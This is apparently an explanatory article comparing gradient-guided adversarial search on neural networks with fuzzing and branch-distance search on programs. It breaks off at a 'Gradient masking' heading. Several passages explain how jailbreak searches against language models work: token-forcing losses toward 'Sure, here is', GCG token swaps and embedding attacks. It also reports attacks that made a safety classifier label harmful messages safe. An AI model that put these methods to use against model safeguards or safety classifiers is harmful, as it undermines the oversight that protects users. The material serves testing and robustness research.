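# Gradient-Guided Search for Model Failures and Discrete Search for Program Bugs

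## Failing inputs in programs and in neural networks

Testing software or a machine-learning model often means searching for failing inputs, which are inputs that make the system do something its testers have defined as wrong. One example is a damaged file that crashes a PDF reader. Other examples are a photograph of a cat that an image classifier labels as a dog because of pixel changes too small for a viewer to notice, and a string of odd characters that gets a language model to answer a request it normally refuses.

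To find failures, people who test programs mostly generate many inputs and run them, or analyze the code to work out which inputs would reach which parts of it. People who test neural networks can also use the gradient, which gives the rate at which a failure score changes with each part of the input, and adjust the input to increase the score. The gradient takes little computation for a network and is usually useless for a program, though this distinction has exceptions.

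### The search problem

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines falsification as the task of finding an input x whose output f(x) violates a specification. The survey concerns machines under software control, such as aircraft and self-driving cars, but the definition also applies to programs and neural networks. Falsification requires a system f, a space of possible inputs, and a test that separates acceptable outputs from failing ones. The survey treats estimating the probability of failure as a separate task. A single failing input is enough for falsification but gives little information about that probability.

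Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, call the test for failure the bug oracle and note that early tools checked only whether the program crashed. This crude test is still used because it requires no knowledge of what the program is for. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, applied it to ten Linux utilities, each in a human-written version and a version that AI agents had written from the documentation. Counting both crashes and hangs as failures, they found 19 distinct failures in the human-written programs and 5 in the AI-written ones.

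Those totals depend on what the test counts as a failure. The AI-written version of tnftp, a file-transfer program, silently discards non-ASCII characters typed at its prompt, while the human-written version accepts them. A user might call that a bug, but it isn't counted because it is neither a crash nor a hang. Both versions of the calculator dc are counted as hanging when asked to raise one huge number to the power of another, although the calculation should finish given enough time and memory. Testers have to choose a time limit for hangs. In one set of tests of grep, the text-search utility, the limit was ten seconds.

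Neural networks seldom crash, so a test for failure has to check the content of the output. This is easy enough for a classifier if the correct label is known. For a language model, judging whether a reply is harmful may require a human reader or a second model.

### Fuzzers and other gradient-free searches

The simplest way to search for failing inputs is to try random ones, and it works surprisingly well. Ichikawa (2025), in *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing*, describes the best-known early trial, which Barton Miller and colleagues ran in 1990. They had noticed that noise on telephone lines crashed programs during remote logins, so they fed random characters to 88 UNIX utilities. Between 25 and 33 percent of the programs they tested crashed or hung. They called the program that generated the characters "fuzz", which gave fuzzing its name.

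A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes and other faults. Many fuzzers start from seeds, which are existing inputs, often well-formed ones, and make new inputs by mutating them, that is, changing them slightly. In the basic loop Ichikawa describes, the fuzzer chooses a seed, mutates it, runs the program on the result, saves the mutated input if the program crashes, and repeats until time runs out. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) describes a refinement used by most current fuzzers, which also keep mutated inputs that produce "interesting" behaviour short of a crash, such as reaching code that no earlier input had reached.

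Shafique and colleagues ran both the older, purely random kind of fuzzer and a newer one, AFL++. The random tests comprised 4,280 cases and about 12 gigabytes of data. For AFL++, they prepared a small set of seeds for each utility, some valid and some deliberately awkward (empty, malformed or very long). The random tests exposed 7 crashes and 4 hangs, and AFL++ exposed 10 crashes and 7 hangs. AFL++ found all four of the random tests' hangs but none of their crashes, partly because three of those seven crashes were in the file viewer `less`, which AFL++ could not test because it needs a terminal.

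Both fuzzers use gradient-free search, which relies only on the results of running the system on chosen inputs. White-box access means access to a program's code or a model's weights (the numbers set during training), not just to outputs. The fuzzing literature uses these colour terms slightly differently. For Manès and colleagues, a black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs, a grey-box fuzzer also collects partial information about each run, such as which code it executed, and a white-box fuzzer analyses the program's logic to construct inputs. A tester can therefore have white-box access to a program and still run a black-box fuzzer on it.

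### What a gradient is and what it costs

Suppose the search has a number it is trying to raise or lower, its objective. The gradient is the list of rates at which the objective changes as each part of the input changes slightly. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, work through a small example with two inputs:

y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂)

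At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, the value of y is 11.652 and the gradient is (5.5, 1.716). Based on the first entry, raising x₁ by 0.01 should raise y by 0.055, and recomputing y confirms this to three decimal places. Such estimates are accurate only near that point. Based on the gradient, moving x₂ from 5 to 8 should add 5.15 to y, but the true increase is 4.05.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that makes training large networks practical, computes both entries in one run. It first does the calculation forwards and stores the intermediate results: ln(2) = 0.693, 2 × 5 = 10, and sin(5) = −0.959. Then it works back from y, computing how strongly y depends on each one. Here y rises one for one with the logarithm and the product, and falls one for one with the sine. The input x₂ affects y through the product, at a rate of 2 (the value of x₁), and through the sine, at a rate of −cos(5) = −0.284. Together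 these give 2 − 0.284 = 1.716. The input x₁ affects y through the logarithm, at a rate of 1/2, and through the product, at a rate of 5, which gives 5.5.

A neural network is the same kind of calculation with far more steps. In training, engineers use the rates for the weights to adjust the weights and reduce errors. Baydin and colleagues point out that the same backward pass can also yield the rates for the inputs. A search for failing inputs holds the weights fixed and uses the input rates to adjust the inputs.

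This is attractive because computing a full gradient takes at most a fixed multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the objective once, regardless of the number of inputs. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this the cheap gradient principle. The multiple depends on what one counts. Baydin and colleagues give a guaranteed ceiling of 6 and a typical value of 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at "often about 4 to 5". For polynomials, Baur and Strassen proved a bound of 5.

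The method of finite differences instead measures the rates directly, by nudging one input, running the system again, and dividing the change in the objective by the size of the nudge. It requires no white-box access, so it counts as gradient-free search even though it estimates the gradient. Because every input needs its own nudge, a function of P inputs takes P + 1 runs, or 2P for a more accurate version that nudges in both directions (Blondel and Roulet, 2024, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so estimating one gradient this way would take 150,529 runs of the classifier. Backpropagation computes the gradient with only as much computation as a handful of runs.

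Baydin and colleagues timed finite differences and backpropagation on a formula from thermodynamics. With 8 variables, finite differences already took about 7 times as long as a single evaluation of the formula, and with 50 variables about 29 times. Backpropagation took about twice as long as a single evaluation in both cases. However, it uses extra memory to store the intermediate results of the forward pass for the backward pass, and it requires white-box access.

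### A program that crashes only at 1000

Suppose a program reads a number x and crashes only when x equals 1000. If each run scores 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the score is 0 at x = 3, at x = 999 and at x = 5,000,000. If we treat x as a real number, the slope is zero everywhere except at 1000, where the score jumps and the slope is undefined. The score therefore gives a search that has reached 999 no indication that it is close.

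This example is ordinary, because programs make decisions by comparing values. Blondel and Roulet show that the basic comparisons (greater than, less than, equal, not equal) can all be written in terms of a step function, which is constant on either side of its jump. The derivative of a comparison therefore exists almost everywhere and is zero wherever it exists. Blondel and Roulet call such derivatives "uninformative" because an algorithm can compute them but they don't help.

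Programs can be differentiated, even when they contain branches, loops and recursion. Backpropagation in its general form handles these because any single run reduces to a fixed list of arithmetic operations. If our program returns 3x whenever it does not crash, the derivative of its output at x = 999 is 3. That derivative is correct, but it describes only the path the run took, and the crash is on the other path.

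Random guessing is also slow. If x is a 32-bit number, a random guess hits one particular value with probability 1 in 2³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion, as Ichikawa notes of a similar equality check. At a thousand runs per second, finding that value takes about fifty days on average. Real programs contain many such checks, and an input must often pass one to reach the next. *NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes the function that returns 1 for a bug and 0 otherwise as mostly flat with a few very sharp transitions, and therefore too irregular to optimize efficiently.

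A search can get around the plateau by replacing the all-or-nothing score with a graded one, such as the distance between x and 1000 (a branch distance) or the amount of new code that an input reaches (coverage). Another way is to train a neural network to imitate the program and then use the network's gradient, as NEUZZ does. However, Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) observe in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* that a smooth imitation must differ from the program exactly at the program's jumps.

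An image classifier usually has no such plateau. Before it outputs a label, it computes a numerical score for each possible label through long chains of multiplications and additions, with mostly gentle functions in between. Brightening one pixel slightly might lower the score for "cat" from 0.9312 to 0.9311. That change is tiny, but it has a sign and a size, and backpropagation computes the corresponding figure for every pixel at once. The useful slope is in these scores, because the label itself stays "cat" until another score exceeds the one for "cat", then changes as abruptly as a program crashes.

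### Text is discrete too

Language models do not fit the contrast drawn so far between smooth networks and discrete programs, because their inputs are discrete even though their internal calculations are smooth.

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are often words or parts of words, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The model first converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers that it can compute with. Blondel and Roulet write this conversion as a matrix multiplication. Each token has a one-hot vector, as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else. In a vocabulary consisting only of "the", "cat" and "dog", the one-hot vector for "cat" is (0, 1, 0). The model stores a matrix with one column per token, and multiplying this matrix by a token's one-hot vector gives that token's column, which is its embedding.

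The model's scores change gradually as the embeddings change, and backpropagation gives a gradient with respect to every number in every embedding, or with respect to the entries of the one-hot vectors. But the search cannot follow that gradient freely, because a small step away from the embedding of "cat" generally lands on a point that is not the embedding of any token, and nobody can type it. The available inputs are isolated points, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of 20 tokens.

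Pixels are also discrete, since image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. But neighbouring values are close together and ordered, so rounding to the nearest one has little effect. Tokens have no such order, and replacing one with another makes the embedding jump. The gradient's prediction can be far off over a jump, as it was in the two-variable example when x₂ went from 5 to 8. Search methods such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) therefore use these predictions to shortlist token swaps, then run the real model to check them.

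## Turning failure into a quantity the search can improve

A yes-or-no result cannot guide a search, as the program that crashes only at 1000 shows. Whether a language model answers or refuses a forbidden request is also a yes-or-no result. Both searches instead need a number that changes while the system is still behaving correctly and tends to improve as the input gets closer to causing a failure.

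The choice of substitute determines what the search can find, because the search improves the substitute whether or not this leads to a failure. In search-based software testing, which treats test generation as an optimization problem, researchers call the substitute a fitness function. *Learning How to Search* (2021) points out that the resulting tests have the properties the fitness function rewards. If it rewards running new code, the search produces inputs that run a lot of code, faulty or not.

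### Margins, forced tokens and internal features

For an image classifier, a common substitute is the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If the correct label, "cat", scores 4.1 and the runner-up, "dog", scores 3.6, the margin is 0.5, and the search tries to push it below zero. A negative margin always means a wrong label, so reaching that target guarantees a failure.

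Many searches instead try to raise the loss used in training, which is typically minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. The loss tracks failure less exactly than the margin does, because a wrong answer can have a lower loss than a correct one. For example, if a classifier shown a cat gives "cat" a probability of 0.45 and two other labels 0.30 and 0.25, it is correct, with a loss of 0.80. If it gives "cat" 0.48 and "dog" 0.52, it is wrong, but the loss is only 0.73. Neither the loss nor the margin measures whether the altered picture still shows a cat, so searches usually also limit how far the pixels may change.

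For a language model, the searcher can pick a target text, such as "Sure, here is", and try to make the model more likely to produce it. *Claudini* (2026), a study of AI agents that devise attack algorithms, gives the usual definition of the token-forcing loss for target tokens t₁ to t_T:

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | prompt containing x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the part of the prompt that the search may change, and p is the probability the model gives to each target token after the earlier target tokens. Suppose the target has three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 2.30 + 0.69 + 0.22, or about 3.22. The probability of the whole target is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, so a model that samples from these probabilities would produce it 4 percent of the time.

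The loss is useful because it can fall a long way while every reply is still a refusal. It also falls more when the same increase in probability goes to a less likely token. Raising the first token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.69, while raising the third's from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.12.

However, the loss covers only the target tokens, so it is close to zero when a model writes "Sure, here is", even though the model can then decline, change the subject or give instructions that don't work. A model may also comply fully in a reply that opens with other words, and the loss then stays high.

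This problem is smaller when the target is itself the failure. *Claudini* attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The target was a complete reply that judged a harmful message to be safe, so a model that produced it had failed by definition. Methods that reached a lower loss also produced more failures. On 40 held-out harmful requests, five attack methods reached average losses of 1.23, 1.02, 0.91, 0.37 and 0.23 and succeeded on 30, 40, 48, 75 and 80 percent of the requests, respectively.

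A search can also target a model's internal activations. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal numbers as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The search objective is the activation of one chosen feature. This might help when the behaviour of interest has no fixed wording, but a feature can be strongly active without the behaviour occurring. For example, a feature that responds to text about fraud could be very active while the model explains how to avoid being defrauded.

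A search for high activations can also fail for the simpler reason that it can only add tokens at the end of the prompt. Cardoso and colleagues imagine a feature that responds only to the token "foo", with the activation measured at the last token. Such a search would settle on "foo foo foo", although changing the earlier words might raise the activation further. Their method also inserts tokens in the middle of the prompt and penalizes text to which the model assigns a low probability.

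### Coverage and branch distance

Fuzzers that keep inputs because they reach new code use code coverage as their substitute for failure. One form is edge coverage, the set of jumps between blocks of code that an input makes a program take. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) place it between statement coverage, which is easier to achieve but weaker at exposing bugs, and path coverage, which is stronger but takes a lot of work.

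The difference between statement coverage and edge coverage matters even in a tiny program. Suppose a program sets y to 1 if x is greater than 5, and then prints y. With x = 6, it runs every statement and works, so statement coverage is complete. Edge coverage is still missing the jump that skips the assignment. With x = 3, the program takes that jump and crashes, because y has no value. Path coverage counts every combination of jumps, so ten such conditions in a row have 20 outcomes but 1,024 possible paths.

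Edge coverage rewards partial progress when a program makes several checks in turn, because passing each one reaches a new edge. It doesn't measure progress within a single check. In the program that crashes only when x equals 1000, the inputs 600 and 900 take the same edges, even though 900 is closer to 1000.

Branch distance fills that gap. Webb Miller and David Spooner introduced the idea in 1976, and Bogdan Korel developed it further in 1990. For the test "x equals 1000", the branch distance is |x − 1000|, which is 400 at x = 600 and 100 at x = 900. Moving from 600 to 900 therefore counts as progress, even though the program behaves identically on both inputs. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) uses the same formula for the test "x equals 42" and notes that a search using it cannot get stuck on a plateau or in a false optimum.

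Inequalities work similarly. If a condition requires a whole number x to exceed 50, *Automated Test Generation for Scratch Programs* (2022) gives the distance for x = 42 as |50 − 42| + 1 = 9. The 1 is added because x = 50 would still fail the condition.

If the condition sits inside other conditions, an input may never reach it, and then it has no distance to measure. Search tools therefore also count the approach level, which *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023) defines as the number of conditions guarding the target that the run did not encounter. *SHIFT* (2026) combines the two in one score, to be lowered:

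F = approach level + (1 − 1.001^−d)

Here d is the branch distance at the condition where the run went the wrong way. The second term is always below 1, so an input that gets past an outer condition scores lower than any input that fails there. Suppose the crash requires a setting to equal 7 and then x to equal 1000. An input with the setting at 3 never reaches the condition on x and is 4 away from meeting the condition on the setting, so it scores 1.004. With the setting at 7, the score is 0.330 at x = 600, 0.095 at x = 900 and 0 at x = 1000. The later section on path constraints covers how a search lowers this score.

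Coverage and branch distance both measure whether an input reaches a piece of code, and reaching code is often not enough to make it fail. A line that computes 100/(x − 7) fails only at x = 7, but a test with x = 3 gets full credit for running it. A newly covered edge may also lead only to a harmless error message.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Yan and colleagues describe the link between code coverage and software quality as well established, citing a long list of studies. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2014 study by Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes that found no strong correlation between coverage and how effective a set of tests is. Either way, tests cannot expose a fault in code they never run.

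### Comparisons that leave no slope

Branch distance works only when a branch compares values that can get gradually closer. Programs often reduce such a comparison to true or false before branching on it, and testers call the variable that holds the result a flag. If a program stores whether x equals 1000 and later branches on the stored result, the distance is the same when x is 600, 900 or 999. *Advanced White-Box Heuristics for Search-Based Fuzzing of REST APIs* (2023) gives the example of a text comparison, `x.equals("Hello")`, which returns false for both "Hellp" and "zebra".

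Testers can often restore the slope that guides the search by rewriting the program before testing it, a technique called testability transformation. For instance, a text comparison could return how far each character is from the required one. Scratch, a visual programming language for beginners, has a block that reports only whether two figures on the screen are touching. *Automated Test Generation for Scratch Programs* replaces that result with the distance between the figures, so that a search can measure whether they are getting closer.

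No such rewriting helps with a hash, a function that scrambles its input into a number. One toy hash multiplies x by 7,919 and keeps the remainder after division by 10,007. If a program crashes when this hash equals 3,463, the only crashing input from 0 to 10,006 is x = 1000. At x = 999, the hash is 5,551, which is 2,088 from the target. At x = 607, it is 3,473, which is only 10 away. A search guided by this distance would favor 607 over 999, although 999 differs from the crashing input by only 1. The hashes used in security scramble their inputs far more thoroughly.

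### Neuron coverage

A trained network's code has few branches, so code coverage is a poor measure of how well a set of inputs has tested the network. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input ran 100 percent of the code in most of the networks they tested. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. A neuron is one of the small computing units that make up a network, and it counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold. If a single test picture activates five of a network's eight neurons, the coverage is 5/8, or 62.5 percent.

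DeepXplore needs several networks trained for the same task. It starts from an input to which they all give the same label c, picks one network j at random, and uses the gradient to raise this objective:

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x)

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to label c, and f_n(x) is the output of a neuron n that no test has yet activated. The first two terms lower network j's probability for label c while keeping the other networks' probabilities high. The last term raises coverage, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the terms. When the networks disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the input by hand. On average, DeepXplore found an input that caused a disagreement within a second on a laptop. In one case, darkening a road scene made a driving network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left.

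The objective rewards disagreement directly as well as coverage, so the speed of these discoveries does not show that coverage helped. Pei and colleagues note that high neuron coverage alone may not produce many errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the failures reported for such methods more likely came from the adversarial part of the search than from high coverage.

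*TensorFuzz* (2018) stays closer to ordinary fuzzing. It mutates inputs without using gradients and keeps an input if the network's activations for it are far enough from the nearest set already recorded. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), TensorFuzz beat random search on three kinds of problem: calculations that produce an invalid number, disagreements between a model and a lower-precision version of it, and undesirable behaviour in a model that generates text letter by letter. The first two are more like conventional software bugs than misclassified photographs are.

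### Whether neuron coverage tracks faults

One early objection was that neuron coverage is too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100 percent coverage. But coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues scaled each neuron's output to between 0 and 1 and found that the unaltered test images covered an average of 86 percent of neurons at a threshold of 0, but only 1 percent at 0.75.

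In their main experiment, they checked whether test sets with higher coverage expose more failures. They took two standard gradient attacks on classifiers and added a term that spreads activity more evenly across neurons, which raises coverage. By varying the settings of this term, they generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks that recognize digits, recognize objects or steer cars. They then correlated coverage with the share of images on which the attack succeeded, separately for each combination of network, attack and threshold. Of 64 correlations, 2 were strong and positive, and 33 were negative.

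As the weight on the coverage term rose from zero to its maximum, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65 to 35 percent. Part of that fall may have nothing to do with coverage, because almost any second goal would make an attack worse at its first. But if coverage were a good guide to failures, pursuing it should have helped.

A search can raise coverage without testing the network more thoroughly. In one experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 images of each handwritten digit and altered them to raise coverage by about 40 percent. The network then labelled 45 percent of the images as an 8. Images of 8s activate more neurons than images of most other digits, so making everything resemble an 8 was an easy way to raise coverage. The researchers also ran DeepXplore and a similar tool, DeepTest, and many of the generated driving scenes were completely white but still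 carried their original steering labels.

Yan and colleagues tested the link between coverage and robustness in another way, on eight networks and three image datasets. They added 2,500 adversarial images to the training data in ten steps, each time choosing the images that raised coverage most and then retraining the network. If coverage worked as it is supposed to for programs, the networks should have become steadily more robust. None of the 11 measures of robustness improved steadily, and their correlations with coverage were mostly weak.

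They also compared DeepHunter, a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage, with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction given by the gradient. Each method generated 1,000 images per network. The networks misclassified 89 to 100 percent of the PGD images and 62 to 94 percent of the DeepHunter images, and PGD had the higher rate on seven of the eight networks. When the researchers modified PGD to limit changes in coverage, it still succeeded almost every time. Networks evidently have many failures that change coverage little, so a search for new coverage is not directed toward them.

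In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with an additional dataset and a larger network, and again found gradient methods better at exposing failures (p < 0.001). They also retrained networks on two groups of misclassified images, one that had raised coverage and one that had not. The retrained networks did not differ significantly on any of 11 quality measures. The smallest p-value was 0.079, so a modest benefit from raising coverage remains possible.

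Coverage-guided fuzzing did find different failures, though. DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, unlike the gradient attacks in these studies. Yang and colleagues found that retraining on gradient attacks made networks less accurate on DeepHunter's images. Conversely, Yan and colleagues found that networks retrained on coverage-guided images still had almost zero accuracy under PGD. Rotation and blurring do not fully explain this, because Yang and colleagues found that retraining still failed to repair the networks when they restricted DeepHunter to changing pixel values.

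### Improved criteria

Supporters of coverage responded with finer measures. One divides the range of each neuron's output into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Surprise coverage compares a test's activations with those from the training data. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions and reports that this helps assess how diverse a test set is.

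Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, may be the most ambitious of these measures. It drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that coverage measured this way can fall when tests are added. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

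Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any input that does not raise the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same tests 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42 percent below the highest. They also found that the last layer of the network contributed over 89 percent of the total, although the measure was meant to reflect every layer.

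Kim and colleagues object to how both sides have tested coverage, not to coverage in general, and two of them helped develop surprise coverage. Most studies count only adversarial examples as faults, but developers also have to find coding mistakes, badly chosen training settings and ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong. A test set of only unusual cases might expose many faults while covering little, so a weak correlation between coverage and attack success does not show whether coverage is useful for broader testing.

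They suggest judging each measure by whether it helps to find varied faults, ideally ones that developers really made. In a small trial, they deliberately introduced faults into 101 copies of an image classifier. The original test images exposed 44 of the faulty copies, and a set of adversarially altered images exposed 46. The alterations had not changed the labels the original network gave, and Yuan and colleagues had treated the altered images as a weak test set. The difference is too small to rank the two sets, but it undermines the assumption that the altered images were weaker. No comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks exists yet, so such comparisons have to rely mostly on artificial ones.

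## Gradient search on continuous inputs such as images

A gradient-guided search needs a step size, a rule for how often to recompute the gradient and a limit on how much the input may change. Researchers worked out most of the standard choices for images between 2013 and 2020.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from an image x that a classifier labels correctly and looked for the smallest change r that produces some other label l. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimized

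c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel in its valid range. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the classifier becomes more confident in label l. They adjusted the constant c to get the wrong label with as small a change as possible. Their optimizer, L-BFGS, uses the gradients from successive steps to estimate how the objective curves.

They always found such a change for the images and networks they tried. Random noise was far less effective. On one small network for handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel caused an error on every image. Noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5 percent of the images.

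### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this optimization with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the training loss for the correct label y, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The attack takes a single run of backpropagation and moves each pixel up or down by ε, whichever would raise the loss.

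The method ignores the size of each gradient entry and uses only its sign. This looks wasteful, but it is the best choice if the loss changes linearly and each pixel has its own limit, because a pixel that uses its full allowance takes nothing away from the others. (NEUZZ later borrowed the gradient's sign to decide whether to raise or lower a byte in a program's input.)

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a network that misclassified about 1 percent of ordinary handwritten digits. With ε = 0.25, the network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits. For a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent.

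### How thousands of small changes add up

Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, which is how many numbers a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the search may change each input by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every input moves in the gradient's direction, the contributions all have the same sign and the score shifts by

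3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If each input moves up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is then zero, with a standard deviation of

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The ratio between the two is √3,072, or about 55. It grows with the number of inputs, and for a 224 by 224 colour image it would be about 388.

In the earlier example, a margin of 0.5 separated "cat" from "dog". If that margin were this weighted sum, moving each input by just over 4/255 in the gradient's direction would close it. Moving each input by the full 8/255 with randomly chosen signs would close it less than once in 10¹⁷⁹ attempts.

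The factor of 55 compares the gradient with blind guessing, but a gradient-free search can learn from its results. For example, finite differences would find the sign of every weight in 3,073 runs, although backpropagation takes far less computation.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are close enough to linear for this kind of sum to explain why tiny changes make them misclassify images. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner moved images in a straight line toward their altered versions and found that the target label's score changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more bends in the network's output along the FGSM direction than along random directions, which is evidence against the linear explanation. Both findings could be right, since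 a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. But each bend makes the gradient at the original image less reliable, so it helps to recompute the gradient along the way.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with smaller moves:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size is α. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the projection Π returns it to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. After four upward steps it reaches 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection puts it back at 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step moves the pixel down to 106.

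*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used these values of ε and α on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Small steps keep the gradient accurate from one step to the next, but there must be enough of them to cross the allowed range. The range here is 16 units wide, and twenty steps can cover 40 units.

They trained a network on failing inputs found by PGD, a defence called adversarial training, and then attacked it. The network correctly classified 87.3 percent of the ordinary images, 56.1 percent of those altered by FGSM, 50.0 percent after seven steps of PGD and 45.8 percent after twenty.

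PGD's extra steps make it succeed more often than FGSM but take more time. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, measured this trade-off on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by changing its embeddings directly without requiring them to match real tokens. FGSM succeeded on 12.6 percent of harmful requests and ten-step PGD on 35.6 percent. But FGSM processed 5.1 requests per second and PGD only 0.5, so FGSM produced more than three times as many successes per second. PGD is therefore better for checking whether a particular input has a failing neighbour, and FGSM is better for producing many failing inputs quickly.

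PGD can also restart from different random points within the allowed range, in case one run gets stuck. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image were tightly clustered. This suggests that restarts add little, although they did find some extra failures on an adversarially trained digit classifier. One run of 40 steps left accuracy at 93.2 percent, and 20 such runs lowered it to 90.4 percent. A single run of 100 steps lowered it to 91.8 percent with an eighth of the computation used by the 20 shorter runs. It therefore makes sense to lengthen the run first and use any remaining computation for restarts.

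### Measuring the size of a change

The limit ε restricts the largest change to any one pixel value, a measure called the L∞ distance. Two common alternatives are L2, the straight-line distance between the images, and L0, the number of pixels that differ. Changing all 3,072 inputs by 8/255 gives an L∞ distance of 0.031 and an L2 distance of 1.74. Changing one input from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on both measures. The faint change across the whole image is therefore much smaller than the single-input change under L∞, but larger under L2.

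L∞ suits faint changes across the whole image and makes the best step easy to compute. Under L2, the best small step is proportional to the gradient, so influential pixels change more. L0 suits damage confined to a few pixels, but it has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner run an L2 search repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that contribute least.

None of these measures matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. The limit also has to be small enough that the original label stays correct. Mądry and colleagues point out that if every pixel may change by more than 0.5, the search can turn any image into a uniform grey.

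### The Carlini–Wagner objective

PGD looks for a failure within a fixed limit. Carlini and Wagner instead look for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t, as Szegedy and colleagues did, but with a different objective. For L2, they minimize

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Here δ is the change to the image, and Zᵢ is the network's score for label i before it converts the scores into probabilities. The function f decreases as the score for label t approaches the highest score among the other labels. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when the two scores are equal, and from then on the search minimizes only the size of the change. A larger κ makes the search continue until the score for label t is clearly higher.

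If c is too small, the search barely changes the original image, and if c is too large, it moves so quickly toward the wrong label that it changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they write each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and search over w, which can take any value. Cutting off pixel values outside the range instead can leave the search stuck where the gradient is zero.

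They compared seven versions of f on a digit classifier. The version above found a failing input every time. When they computed the same difference from probabilities instead of raw scores, the success rate fell to 44 percent. The usual training loss also succeeded every time, but the changes to the image were about 25 percent larger. Its gradient was roughly half a million times smaller near the original image than near the closest failing input, so no single value of c suited the whole search.

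The resulting changes can be so small that rounding to whole pixel values undoes some of them. When that happens, a short search over neighbouring whole values corrects for the rounding.

### Gradient masking

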